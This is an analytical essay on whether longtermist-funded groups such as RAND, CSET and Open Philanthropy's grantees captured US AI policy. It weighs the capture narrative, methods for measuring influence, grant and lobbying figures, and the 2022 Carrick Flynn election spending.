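# How much have longtermist-funded organizations shaped policy? The evidence from AI law and regulation

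## The organizations, the charge against them and how influence is measured

Longtermism is the view that protecting humanity's long-run future, above all from extinction, is a leading moral priority. Since the mid-2010s, longtermist donors have paid for a good deal of the research and policy work on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI), and the groups they fund now advise legislators and officials in the United States and Europe. How much those groups have changed AI law is disputed. Since 2023, journalists, senators and academics have said that a small network took over AI policy. The groups mostly answer that they gave advice, as think tanks do.

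Many of the donors and the people they pay come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the AI branch of this giving to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans. By 2005 its staff feared that such a system might wipe people out, and they changed course. For years the field relied on modest private gifts. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute, and from 2016 Open Philanthropy built a program on AI risk that soon made it the field's main grantmaker. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, funders and staff moved much of their effort from technical research to policy.

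Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after nearly all the events in dispute. Its policy grantees include think tanks such as the large, long-established RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which publish reports, testify and lend staff to government. It has also funded fellowships through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which covers the salaries of technology specialists working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows. Open Philanthropy also funds advocacy groups like the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 organized a one-sentence public statement on the risk of extinction from AI that the heads of the top AI companies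 signed.

### The capture narrative

The capture narrative is the claim that this money and the people it paid for took control of AI policy. Its best-known statement is Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023. Bordelon found Horizon fellows in several federal departments and in the offices of the three senators who led AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Critics argue that funded staff and experts push long-term dangers to the top of the agenda and nearer problems off it, and that rules motivated by fear of future systems, above all licenses for developers, benefit the companies that already lead.

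Critics on the left care most about the agenda. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that the network's fixation was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing", and feared it would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress gets "one shot" at a technology before its attention moves on. If he is right, time spent on extinction reduces the time left for discrimination. A RAND spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss both at once. The charge of diversion depends on which of them is right, but neither gave figures.

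In December 2023, Bordelon reported that RAND staff had shaped parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. He explained why this troubled people in an interview published that month, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023). As he understood it, Open Philanthropy often attaches few conditions to its money beyond a topic. But he said the sums are hard to refuse, and policy people who doubt the focus on existential risk become reluctant to say so on the record. Funding can shape a debate in this way without anyone giving an instruction. Bordelon also described a harsher theory, that technology money promotes far-off dangers as a deliberate distraction from rules on privacy or copyright, though he added that even critics think most of the people involved are true believers.

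Critics on the right complain that this influence protects incumbents. In September 2024 Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, that Biden's order would "protect powerful and established AI companies" and that it included all six recommendations a RAND official had made in Senate testimony. The letter is inaccurate in places. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but the money had gone the other way. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017. There were, however, real ties to Anthropic. Matheny was a trustee of the body that oversees the company when Biden signed the order in October 2023, though he stepped down that December and Cruz's letter wrongly called him a current member. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy,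 is married to Anthropic's president.

Raji and Cruz both dislike the network, but their criticisms partly conflict. Raji feared that the network would push misinformation off the agenda, while Cruz believed that it had helped to write an order for policing misinformation. They agree that the network's agenda favors incumbents, but whether it does depends on how a rule is designed. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Bordelon that rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) put costs only on rich companies and so help smaller ones. Raji answered that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, which "concentrates existing monopolies". Both can be right, because a reporting duty that starts at a high compute threshold (a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) doesn't burden a start-up,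 but requiring a license before any company can train such a model would hold back a start-up trying to catch up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", which doesn't fit the simplest form of the theory that the network's agenda serves incumbents.

The story also became more accusatory as others repeated it. Within the week, Lazzaro's Fortune article, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". Bordelon's sources had complained of poor disclosure, but he had found many of the fellows on Horizon's own website.

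One reply is that think tanks are supposed to advise governments. Bordelon himself told Schreckinger that it was not very unusual for Matheny and a colleague to leave the White House for RAND and stay close to policy. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both pointed to older programs that place technology fellows in Congress, such as the one run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. This reply addresses the suggestion of impropriety but not the size of the effect, since a normal adviser may have a great deal of influence.

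Another reply is that donors often fund people who already agree with them. Even a hostile account, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), includes some support for this. It describes how Ben Buchanan went from CSET to the White House and worked on chip export controls. Buchanan told the paper that he had worked his whole career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. If so, the grants to CSET did not give him his opinions, though they may have given him time, colleagues and a platform. *Does Money Buy Power* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes most lobbying this way: outside groups help officials who already share their goals by providing research and time that the officials lack. Funding can therefore matter without changing anyone's mind, but that does not mean it caused everything its recipients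 later did.

### Influence as a counterfactual

Counterfactual influence is the difference between the policy a government adopted and the one it would have adopted without the organization. Effective altruists are unusually attached to this way of thinking, and Campos and Schiff illustrate it with a grant to a researcher called Alice. The grant's effect is the progress made with Alice working minus the progress that would have happened anyway. If ten other teams are pursuing the same result, the grant may have achieved very little, however good Alice's paper is. People inside the movement have applied the same reasoning to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some say the grant sped up a dangerous technology. Others, including Moskovitz, reply that OpenAI would simply have raised funds slightly earlier or from someone else.

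A policy might have been adopted even without the funded group. Another advocate might have made the same proposal, or a company might have wanted it. Officials and other experts might have reached the policy for their own reasons, which is called independent convergence. An event such as the release of ChatGPT might have forced officials to act whichever groups were involved. A group may also have no effect on whether a rule exists but a large effect on its date, its threshold or the wording of one clause.

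Licensing shows how hard it is to trace a policy to one source. In an April 2023 email, whose contents RAND confirmed to Bordelon, Jeff Alstott of RAND wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a framework that included licensing, and Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow in his office. These facts suggest a link between donors and the framework, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also urged Congress to adopt licensing, for reasons of his own. The idea would have been in circulation without Alstott, and nobody knows whether it would have been without either man.

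The left's charge is even harder to test, because it concerns laws that were never passed. If a privacy bill never got a hearing, there is no enacted text to compare with what any group wanted.

### Three ways to measure it, and how each fails

For decades, political scientists have studied how to measure influence, mostly that of business lobbies. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) sorted their methods into three approaches, found shortcomings in each, and recommended combining them.

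Preference attainment measures how closely a final policy matches what a group asked for. A researcher lists the group's requests, reads the law and counts how many were met. Cruz's six out of six is a score of this sort. The method takes little work and anyone can repeat it, but it does not show that the group caused the match. A group can score perfectly by asking for what is about to happen anyway, or by borrowing its list from the officials it was advising. Interpreting a score properly requires knowing how often organizations get what they want without trying. *Structural lobbying power* (2026), a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European polities, reports that little is known about this. The count is also easy to bias, since anyone who picks the requests after reading the law can leave out the ones that failed.

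The second approach measures reputation, which Dür calls attributed influence. Researchers ask officials, lobbyists and other insiders who mattered. Insiders see phone calls and corridor meetings that leave no written record, but they may name the groups that are prominent rather than those that had influence. *Explaining why public officials perceive interest groups as influential*, which covered 103 prominent groups and 28 EU legislative proposals, links a group's reputation both to the expertise it brings and to whether officials think of it as an insider. In AI policy, press coverage may also affect the answers, since an official who read Politico in 2023 and then names Open Philanthropy as powerful may be repeating what Politico reported.

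*Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) compared three measures of influence for 312 organizations and other stakeholders in Swiss energy policy: preference attainment, reputation and the groups' own assessments. Nobody has a similar data set for AI, where there are few groups and even fewer laws.

Process tracing means reconstructing a decision step by step from drafts, dates and testimony to test rival explanations of it. It comes closest to showing what would have happened without an organization's influence, because it can show that a clause was absent from a draft before a memo arrived and present afterwards. But it depends on records, which survive unevenly. Public bodies must often release theirs, private foundations need not, and conversations leave none. Researchers can also easily follow a single trail of evidence. Someone who goes through RAND's papers will find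 that RAND was involved, and may never open the file showing that a civil servant had proposed the same clause a year earlier.

### What research on lobbying has found

The largest study of money and policy in Washington gives a reason to start out skeptical. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) objected that most writing on lobbying relies on striking cases, which are unusual. They instead drew a random sample of organizations from federal lobbying reports, weighted toward the more active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the reimbursement of social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002 and identified 214 "sides" (sets of advocates who wanted the same outcome). They recorded each side's resources and followed every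 issue for about four years to see which sides got what they wanted.

Resources barely predicted success. For individual advocates, no resource had a correlation as high as 0.10 with any measure of winning. When Baumgartner and colleagues compared the sides within each issue, the side with more of a given resource won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the resource. They say that if money bought policy, the split should be 80 to 20, or at least 60 to 40. About 60 percent of the campaigns changed nothing. Resources explained less than five percent of the difference between success and failure.

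They were careful not to conclude that money is useless. Rich groups often share a side with poor ones, so both win or lose together, which hides any correlation between money and winning. When one side mobilizes, its rivals do too. And most issues are old, so existing law already reflects what earlier spending won. When they added up each side's resources, the only one associated with winning was mid-level allies in government, such as committee chairs and senior appointees in departments.

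These findings carry over to AI imperfectly. Rules for frontier models were a new subject in 2022, with no settled program to defend and few organized opponents, so two of the usual limits on money's influence were weak. The sample also leaned towards Congress, and Baumgartner and colleagues warn that it may undercount matters settled wholly inside agencies, whereas several of the AI policies in dispute came from the executive branch. Think tanks and foundations made up only six percent of the outside groups they found. The longtermist-funded groups did have senior allies, such as Matheny, although a junior fellow in a senator's office is far less senior than a committee chair.

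The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) sets these results against contrary evidence from the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups do help to predict which policies pass. The two findings are compatible if total spending cancels out while a few entrenched groups at the top still win. Those groups owe much of their success to defending existing policy. A funder that arrived in the 2010s and wanted new rules does not fit that description well. The average over 98 issues also cannot show what happened on any one of them.

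In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared two large American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Both had years of work behind them, ample money, expert plans and business allies. Health care reform became law in 2010, but the carbon cap never reached the Senate floor, and they suggest the difference may have been mainly luck. From this they argue that no single organization ever causes a legislative success, and that evaluating advocacy is a craft, more like intelligence analysis than a clinical trial. They advise funders to judge organizations over many years instead of scoring single campaigns.

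That advice is sensible for someone choosing grants, but it doesn't help a citizen who wants to know whether a particular order was captured. "Trained judgment" is a little too easy an answer to that question, because two trained evaluators with different politics can disagree about the same evidence, though they can at least write down some of their reasoning.

### What a match is worth

Suppose there are two explanations for a policy, influence and independent convergence. A piece of evidence favors influence to the extent that it was likelier to turn up under influence than under convergence. The ratio of the two probabilities is the number by which the odds should change:

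new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under influence ÷ probability under convergence)

An example with invented figures shows the arithmetic. Suppose a group's recommendation would appear in the final text 90 percent of the time if the group had influence, and 60 percent of the time if officials were already moving toward it. Finding it in the text multiplies the odds of influence by 90/60, or 1.5. A reader who thought influence was 50 percent likely should move to 60 percent, and one who began at 25 percent should move to 33 percent. The recommendation's appearance is therefore some evidence of influence, but not much, because good or merely fashionable ideas get into laws by many routes.

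Rarer evidence does much more.

| Evidence (all figures invented) | Chance under influence | Chance under convergence | Odds multiply by | From 50%, moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is in the final text | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| The text uses an odd number that only the group had proposed | 40% | 2% | 20 | 95% |
| A leaked government draft repeats the group's private wording, and is dated after the group sent it | 15% | 0.3% | 50 | 98% |

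An odd number is valuable evidence because officials working alone would hardly ever have chosen it. If five other bodies had already proposed the number, or if it is a round figure, the 2 percent chance of that rises to 30 or 40 percent and the multiplier falls to almost nothing. Dates matter for the same reason. If a group published a number in May because an official had mentioned it in April, the official influenced the group.

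Failing to find evidence of influence also shifts the odds, but by less than finding it does. With the invented figures, failing to find a distinctive number multiplies the odds of influence by 60/98, or about 0.6. Failing to find a leaked draft multiplies them by about 0.85, because leaks are rare even where influence was real. So a search that finds nothing only weakly supports the groups' denials.

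The same arithmetic applies to Cruz's six matches, but the matches aren't independent, because recommendations come in groups. An official who already wanted companies to report on their largest models probably wanted the tests and the security measures as well, so after the first match the other five are much less surprising. Multiplying 1.5 by itself six times, which gives odds of more than 11 to 1, would be valid only if the matches were independent.

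The scheme wrongly treats influence and convergence as rival explanations, when they often coexist. Officials may want a rule but not know where to set the threshold, and a group may give them a number. In that case convergence explains the rule and influence explains the number, so the two need separate odds.

### Why the groups' own accounts mislead

The obvious shortcut is to ask the organizations. They have reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play themselves down, depending on who is listening.

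Advocacy groups want to look effective to donors. Teles and Schmitt write that all advocates have "profound incentives to overstate their own importance", and that many will present themselves as the decisive force behind the same law. According to the University of Exeter's *Higher earning "elite" political lobbyists overstate their own achievements, study shows*, well-paid lobbyists inflate their success more, while those who work for public-interest groups inflate it less or even underrate it. Nonprofits with wealthy backers and good connections share traits with both kinds of lobbyist.

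The same group wants to look independent to the public. American charities also have a legal reason to be cautious, since tax rules limit their political work. For these reasons, the statements Bordelon collected in 2023 stressed independence: Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows, CSET had full discretion over its research, and RAND allowed no funder to affect its conclusions. These may all be true. Both Horizon and Open Philanthropy also said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, but an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so it shows only a leaning toward such candidates.

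RAND gave both kinds of account of the same event. According to Cruz's account to the Senate Commerce Committee, Matheny said in October 2023 that RAND had assisted with the executive order, and after the press took an interest, a spokesperson described initial recommendations for some provisions. Officials are no more neutral. Senator Martin Heinrich's office told Bordelon that the senator "is the decider", but a senator's office would be unlikely to say otherwise.

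Statements are most credible when they go against the speaker's interests. A group that tells its donors it failed, or admits to a hostile reporter that it wrote the clause in question, deserves more belief than one that says what is convenient. Documents dated before a controversy are better evidence than later recollections.

### Who counts as longtermist

Much of the disagreement about the network's size is about who belongs to it. Campos and Schiff warn that sharply dividing people who work on extreme risks from people who work on AI ethics misdescribes many of them, because both groups may care about privacy, misinformation and independent audits. Levine told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy supports many grantees who "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, warn about AI in much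 the same terms as the funded groups, but it would be strange to treat their warnings as a product of the grants.

A longtermist-funded organization is one that takes substantial money from donors who give to reduce catastrophic risks for longtermist reasons, whatever its own staff believe. Funding is easier to check than belief, especially since people learned to avoid the label after the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was effective altruism's most famous donor. CSET clearly qualifies, because almost all its funding in its first years came from Open Philanthropy. RAND qualifies only for its work on AI. The definition misses officials and company employees who hold longtermist views but take no grant, and it includes defense analysts who don't think about the far future.

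AI companies are best treated separately from the funded groups, even where Moskovitz invested in them or Open Philanthropy made a grant. The companies have products to sell, and one of the disputed questions is whether the funded groups serve them. If Anthropic were counted as part of the network, the claim that the network serves Anthropic would be true by definition.

AI policy in the United States and the European Union provides the best test of the charge because the claims there are specific and the records are public. These claims concern a chip rule, an executive order, a chapter of the EU's AI Act and bills in particular state legislatures, and most can be checked against drafts, testimony, grant records and lobbying registers. Bordelon also wrote that researchers tied to effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but that claim is about who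 holds which posts and doesn't cite a clause or number.

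## What the money shows: grants, lobbying and election spending

Money is the easiest part of the charge to check, because charities, lobbyists and campaigns in the United States must disclose much of what they spend. Critics of the longtermist network cite its grants, which should pass a billion dollars in 2026, while its defenders cite technology companies' lobbying and campaign budgets. Both can choose figures that make the other side look richer.

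### What longtermist donors give to AI

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. A recruitment post from May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, also forecast about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, plus more from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient advises.

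Coefficient gave just over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, according to its chief executive (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). By September 2026 it was on track to give $2 billion that year (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Measured against these totals, AI's share of its giving rose from about a third to about half.

Other longtermist donors are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy givers, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million. A figure for the whole field is harder to find. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropy on climate change was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as much as philanthropy on AI safety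 and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million from all donors, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be well under half. Yet the same article describes Coefficient and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of the field. The $168 million may leave out some of Coefficient's AI grants, or the climate comparison may have been meant only as a rough one.

None of these totals separates out policy spending, which is the figure needed to support the capture narrative. Coefficient Giving describes its yearly sums as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". A grant to a think tank might be counted under security, under fieldbuilding or not at all. The 2026 grants that Coefficient highlights are mostly for research: $160 million for Resolution, a new organization working on how to make AI systems do what their developers intend; more than $70 million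 for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory; and $68 million for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. The total has nearly tripled since 2025, but that doesn't show that policy funding tripled.

A rough minimum for policy funding in 2023, when the controversy began, is $29 million. RAND received $16 million in AI gifts that year, and one year's share of the three-year grant that CSET received in 2021 was about $13 million. The total excludes fellowships, advocacy groups and all recipients in Europe. It is a little high for the two think tanks, because RAND spent part of its money on other subjects and may not have spent it all within the year. Even so, funding was in the tens of millions of dollars a year, which is a lot for an area of policy that few legislators had heard of in 2021.

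A better figure may become available because Coefficient moved its American AI policy grants to a separate team in July 2026, as it explained in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient had funded from early on.

Critics sometimes quote the current total when explaining decisions made several years ago. The United States imposed its chip export controls in October 2022, and Biden signed his order on AI in October 2023. Even in 2024, after both decisions, Coefficient committed only about a sixth of what it expects to commit in 2026.

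### What the grant records omit

The searchable grant database has never been complete. It lists grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, with a separate set of principles for which ones to include. The public entries in its two relevant funds add up to about $400 million for AI in 2025, but Coefficient reported $351 million for that year, so even the published figures depend on which categories are counted.

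Gifts from other donors are a larger gap. According to Berger, Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes. Its staff also advise more than 20 people who give to AI safety. These donors make their own decisions and may prefer to avoid publicity.

A total built from the public database probably understates policy funding by more than it understates research funding. In explaining why it wanted more donors, Coefficient Giving wrote that some conservative groups working on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures", and that such groups benefit from donors who are identifiably right of center. European groups likewise benefit from European donors. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees also want less than half of their income to come from any one source. For a think tank with such a rule, the Good Ventures grant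 covers less than half of its budget, and donors advised by the same staff may supply much of the rest. Technical laboratories have less reason to care where their money comes from.

Adding up grants can also mislead in the other direction, by treating every recipient as part of one lobby. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe two papers on whether language models help people make biological weapons. One found that models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, while the other, from RAND, found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy had funded the groups behind both papers. A senator who read only the RAND paper would have had less reason to regulate. Berger and Oehlsen are not neutral judges of how varied their grantees are, but this example is easy to check.

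### RAND and CSET

Open Philanthropy's first grant to RAND was for a study of marijuana legalization, not AI. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains why Good Ventures paid $103,000 towards the study. The grantmakers expected that RAND would produce some report without the money and that the money would make it better. This is a modest claim about counterfactual influence, and funders rarely write one down in advance.

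The AI gifts began in April 2023 with $5.5 million, less than a year after Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became RAND's chief executive. In recommending that gift, Open Philanthropy cited his record in the intelligence community, at CSET and in the White House. A second gift, of $10.5 million, followed that October. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* also mentions some later gifts. Good Ventures publishes its own list, which includes *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The most recent gift, for an AI testing project called Canary, appears in Longterm Wiki's copy of the grants database as *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*.

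| Date | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same, plus RAND's graduate school and a China research center | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | $14 million (elsewhere $16.5 million) | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
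| 2024, probably July | $5 million | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Emerging technology | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | AI evaluation (Canary) | Longterm Wiki |

The amount RAND received therefore depends on which gifts are counted. The AI gifts of 2023 come to $16 million. Adding biosecurity raises that year's figure to $30 million or $32.5 million, depending on which reported amount is used for the biosecurity gift. The AI gifts through September 2025 total $42 million, and all the gifts in the table total $56 million or $58.5 million. Good Ventures lists the biosecurity gift at $14 million, in the same words as Open Philanthropy, so the lower figure has the better support. The total for all subjects and years overstates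 the funding for RAND's work on Biden's order, because most of the money had nothing to do with the order or arrived after Biden signed it.

Six of the seven AI gifts, worth $32 million, went to RAND to spend at Matheny's discretion. Open Philanthropy filed them all under risks from advanced AI, but Matheny put part of the October 2023 gift into RAND's graduate school and research on China. Outsiders can't tell from the record how much reached people who wrote about AI rules. Matheny's discretion supports RAND's statement that funders did not dictate its conclusions. But Open Philanthropy knew his views well when it gave him that discretion, so it didn't need to give instructions.

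RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government agencies, so these gifts were too small to buy control of it. CSET depended on Open Philanthropy far more. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists a January 2019 grant of $55 million over five years to open the center. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists another $38.9 million over three years.

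These three grants add up to $101.9 million. Counting only the first gives $55 million, and some sources still cite $57 million, a figure that seems to predate the 2021 grants. CSET announced in 2021 that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, bringing total funds to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. That increase is about $3 million more than the August grant. CSET did not explain the difference, though it could have been counting another small award. It also named other supporters, but they gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant of October 2024, for example, was $275,000 for one year.

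CSET's money was mostly general support. Its director, Dewey Murdick, said this freed researchers to choose important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". If so, none of the $101.9 million paid for a particular recommendation, and dividing it by the number of policies CSET is supposed to have changed would be meaningless. CSET used the money to build an institution with more than 50 staff. Judging their effect on American chip policy requires other evidence.

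### The $5.2 billion grant

In 2023 The New American, a conservative magazine, retold Politico's account of the network and added that the Center for AI Safety had received "a $5.2 billion grant from Open Philanthropy." Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists the grant as $5,160,000, awarded in November 2022, so "billion" was evidently a mistake for "million."

The $5.2 billion figure was implausible even without the grant record. Smith reported that by September 2026 Coefficient had given away $7 billion in its history, for causes ranging from malaria to animal welfare. A single grant of that size would have been nearly three-quarters of the total, and enough to run CSET for more than 300 years at its average rate from 2019 to 2025.

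Open Philanthropy gave the center another $4.0 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*. In October it gave $1.9 million as an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of operations, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. Together with the first grant, these come to $11.1 million. Politico published its story that same October, so Open Philanthropy was winding down its general support just as the press began to treat the center as one of the funder's main instruments. The center could still have used the earlier money effectively, and it published its statement on extinction risk in May 2023.

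### What the companies spend on lobbying

American law requires quarterly spending reports from anyone who spends more than a set amount on lobbying Congress or federal officials. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, compiles the large technology companies' reports. Tech Oversight's *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026) reproduces Issue One's first-quarter figures, and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day* (2026) gives the second-quarter figures.

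| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Lobbying spending in the first quarter came to $20 million when several more companies and their trade associations are included, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Amazon is not in the table but lobbies on a similar scale. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that it spent $17.9 million in 2025, compared with $13.1 million for Alphabet and $9.4 million for Microsoft. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta again spent the most among the large technology companies, at $5.9 million, according to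 Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

The AI developers are newer to lobbying, and their spending is growing faster. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year before.

Lobbying totals, like grant totals, are inconsistent. POGO put the rise since the second quarter at 23 percent, which implies about $6.1 million for those three companies in that quarter. Issue One's figures for the same three add up to $4.4 million. The gap may come from double counting, since a company's own report normally includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and adding those firms' reports counts that money again. For the first quarter, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*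 (2026) gives $2.9 million for Google, while Issue One gives $4.1 million for its parent company, Alphabet.

A bigger difficulty is that companies report a single sum for all subjects. Meta's $5.9 million covers AI along with children's safety, privacy, taxes and anything else it discussed with officials. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Any such estimate depends on how much of the reported sum the analyst counts when a filing mentions AI.

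OpenSecrets, which compiles lobbying data, counted 158 organizations that lobbied on AI in 2022, 458 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. A handful of these are longtermist-funded groups. Most of those groups are charities, and many American charities choose a spending test that limits even the largest to $1 million a year on lobbying. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent that much about every 16 days. Some groups have set up sister organizations that can lobby without this cap, as the Center for AI Safety did with its Action Fund, but these still spend far less than the large companies.

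### Why the two kinds of figure do not compare

Two comparisons of spending give opposite results, and neither shows who had more influence. Coefficient committed $351 million to AI in 2025, while all the lobbyists in Washington received less than $130 million for work on AI, which seems to support the critics. On registered lobbying alone, however, companies far outspent longtermist-funded organizations.

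A grant usually pays for all of an organization's work, sometimes over three or five years, including salaries, rent, computers, conferences, and research that officials never read. A lobbying report covers three months of contacts with officials and the preparation for them. It leaves out most of what a company does to shape opinion, such as advertising, giving to think tanks, and employing researchers whose papers legislators cite. A company can also threaten to move a factory, or offer its engineers to explain how a model works, without reporting either as a lobbying expense.

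The disclosure law also leaves out much of what think tanks do. Testimony to a congressional committee and written answers to officials' requests for information do not count as lobbying contacts. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for a client does not have to register as that client's lobbyist. A RAND researcher could therefore brief senators' staff and answer questions from the White House without creating a lobbying report. The registered lobbying of the safety groups understates their access, perhaps badly. Comparing only research budgets would overstate the companies' political activity, because their research budgets are far larger than everyone else's and have little to do with politics.

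A fairer comparison would count the people who talk to officials about AI rules, whoever pays them. Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists and Meta for 86 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One. But many of those lobbyists work on other subjects, and there is no register of think-tank staff equivalent to the one for lobbyists.

Companies also spend money to support different AI policies. POGO noted that their positions vary and that some favor more oversight. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and in the second quarter its subjects included export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It outspent OpenAI in both quarters. Anthropic's lobbying shouldn't be counted as longtermist spending, but it shouldn't be added to Meta's either. Brendan Steinhauser, who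 runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but this overlooks both the differences between companies and the donors who gave a few hundred million dollars to AI safety the year before.

### Elections, where the result is visible

The effect of money is easier to judge in elections than in legislation, because the sums are public and there is a clear winner. The most expensive test of longtermist money in an election came in 2022, when Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million to support Carrick Flynn in the Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. Protect Our Future was a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates) funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Flynn had never held office. He had worked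 on AI policy at CSET and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he campaigned largely on preventing pandemics.

Flynn lost in May to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator who got about twice as many votes. His rivals had made an issue of the money, and local voters had reason to wonder why a cryptocurrency billionaire cared so much about their district. The advertisements probably gained Flynn votes, since he started as a near-unknown and came second in a crowded field, but they may also have lost him some.

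Protect Our Future also backed winners, including Lucy McBath of Georgia, but she was already a well-known member of Congress and might have won without its support. Spending $10 million on a newcomer is a much harder test of whether the money matters, because a donor who backs several strong candidates will have some winners either way.

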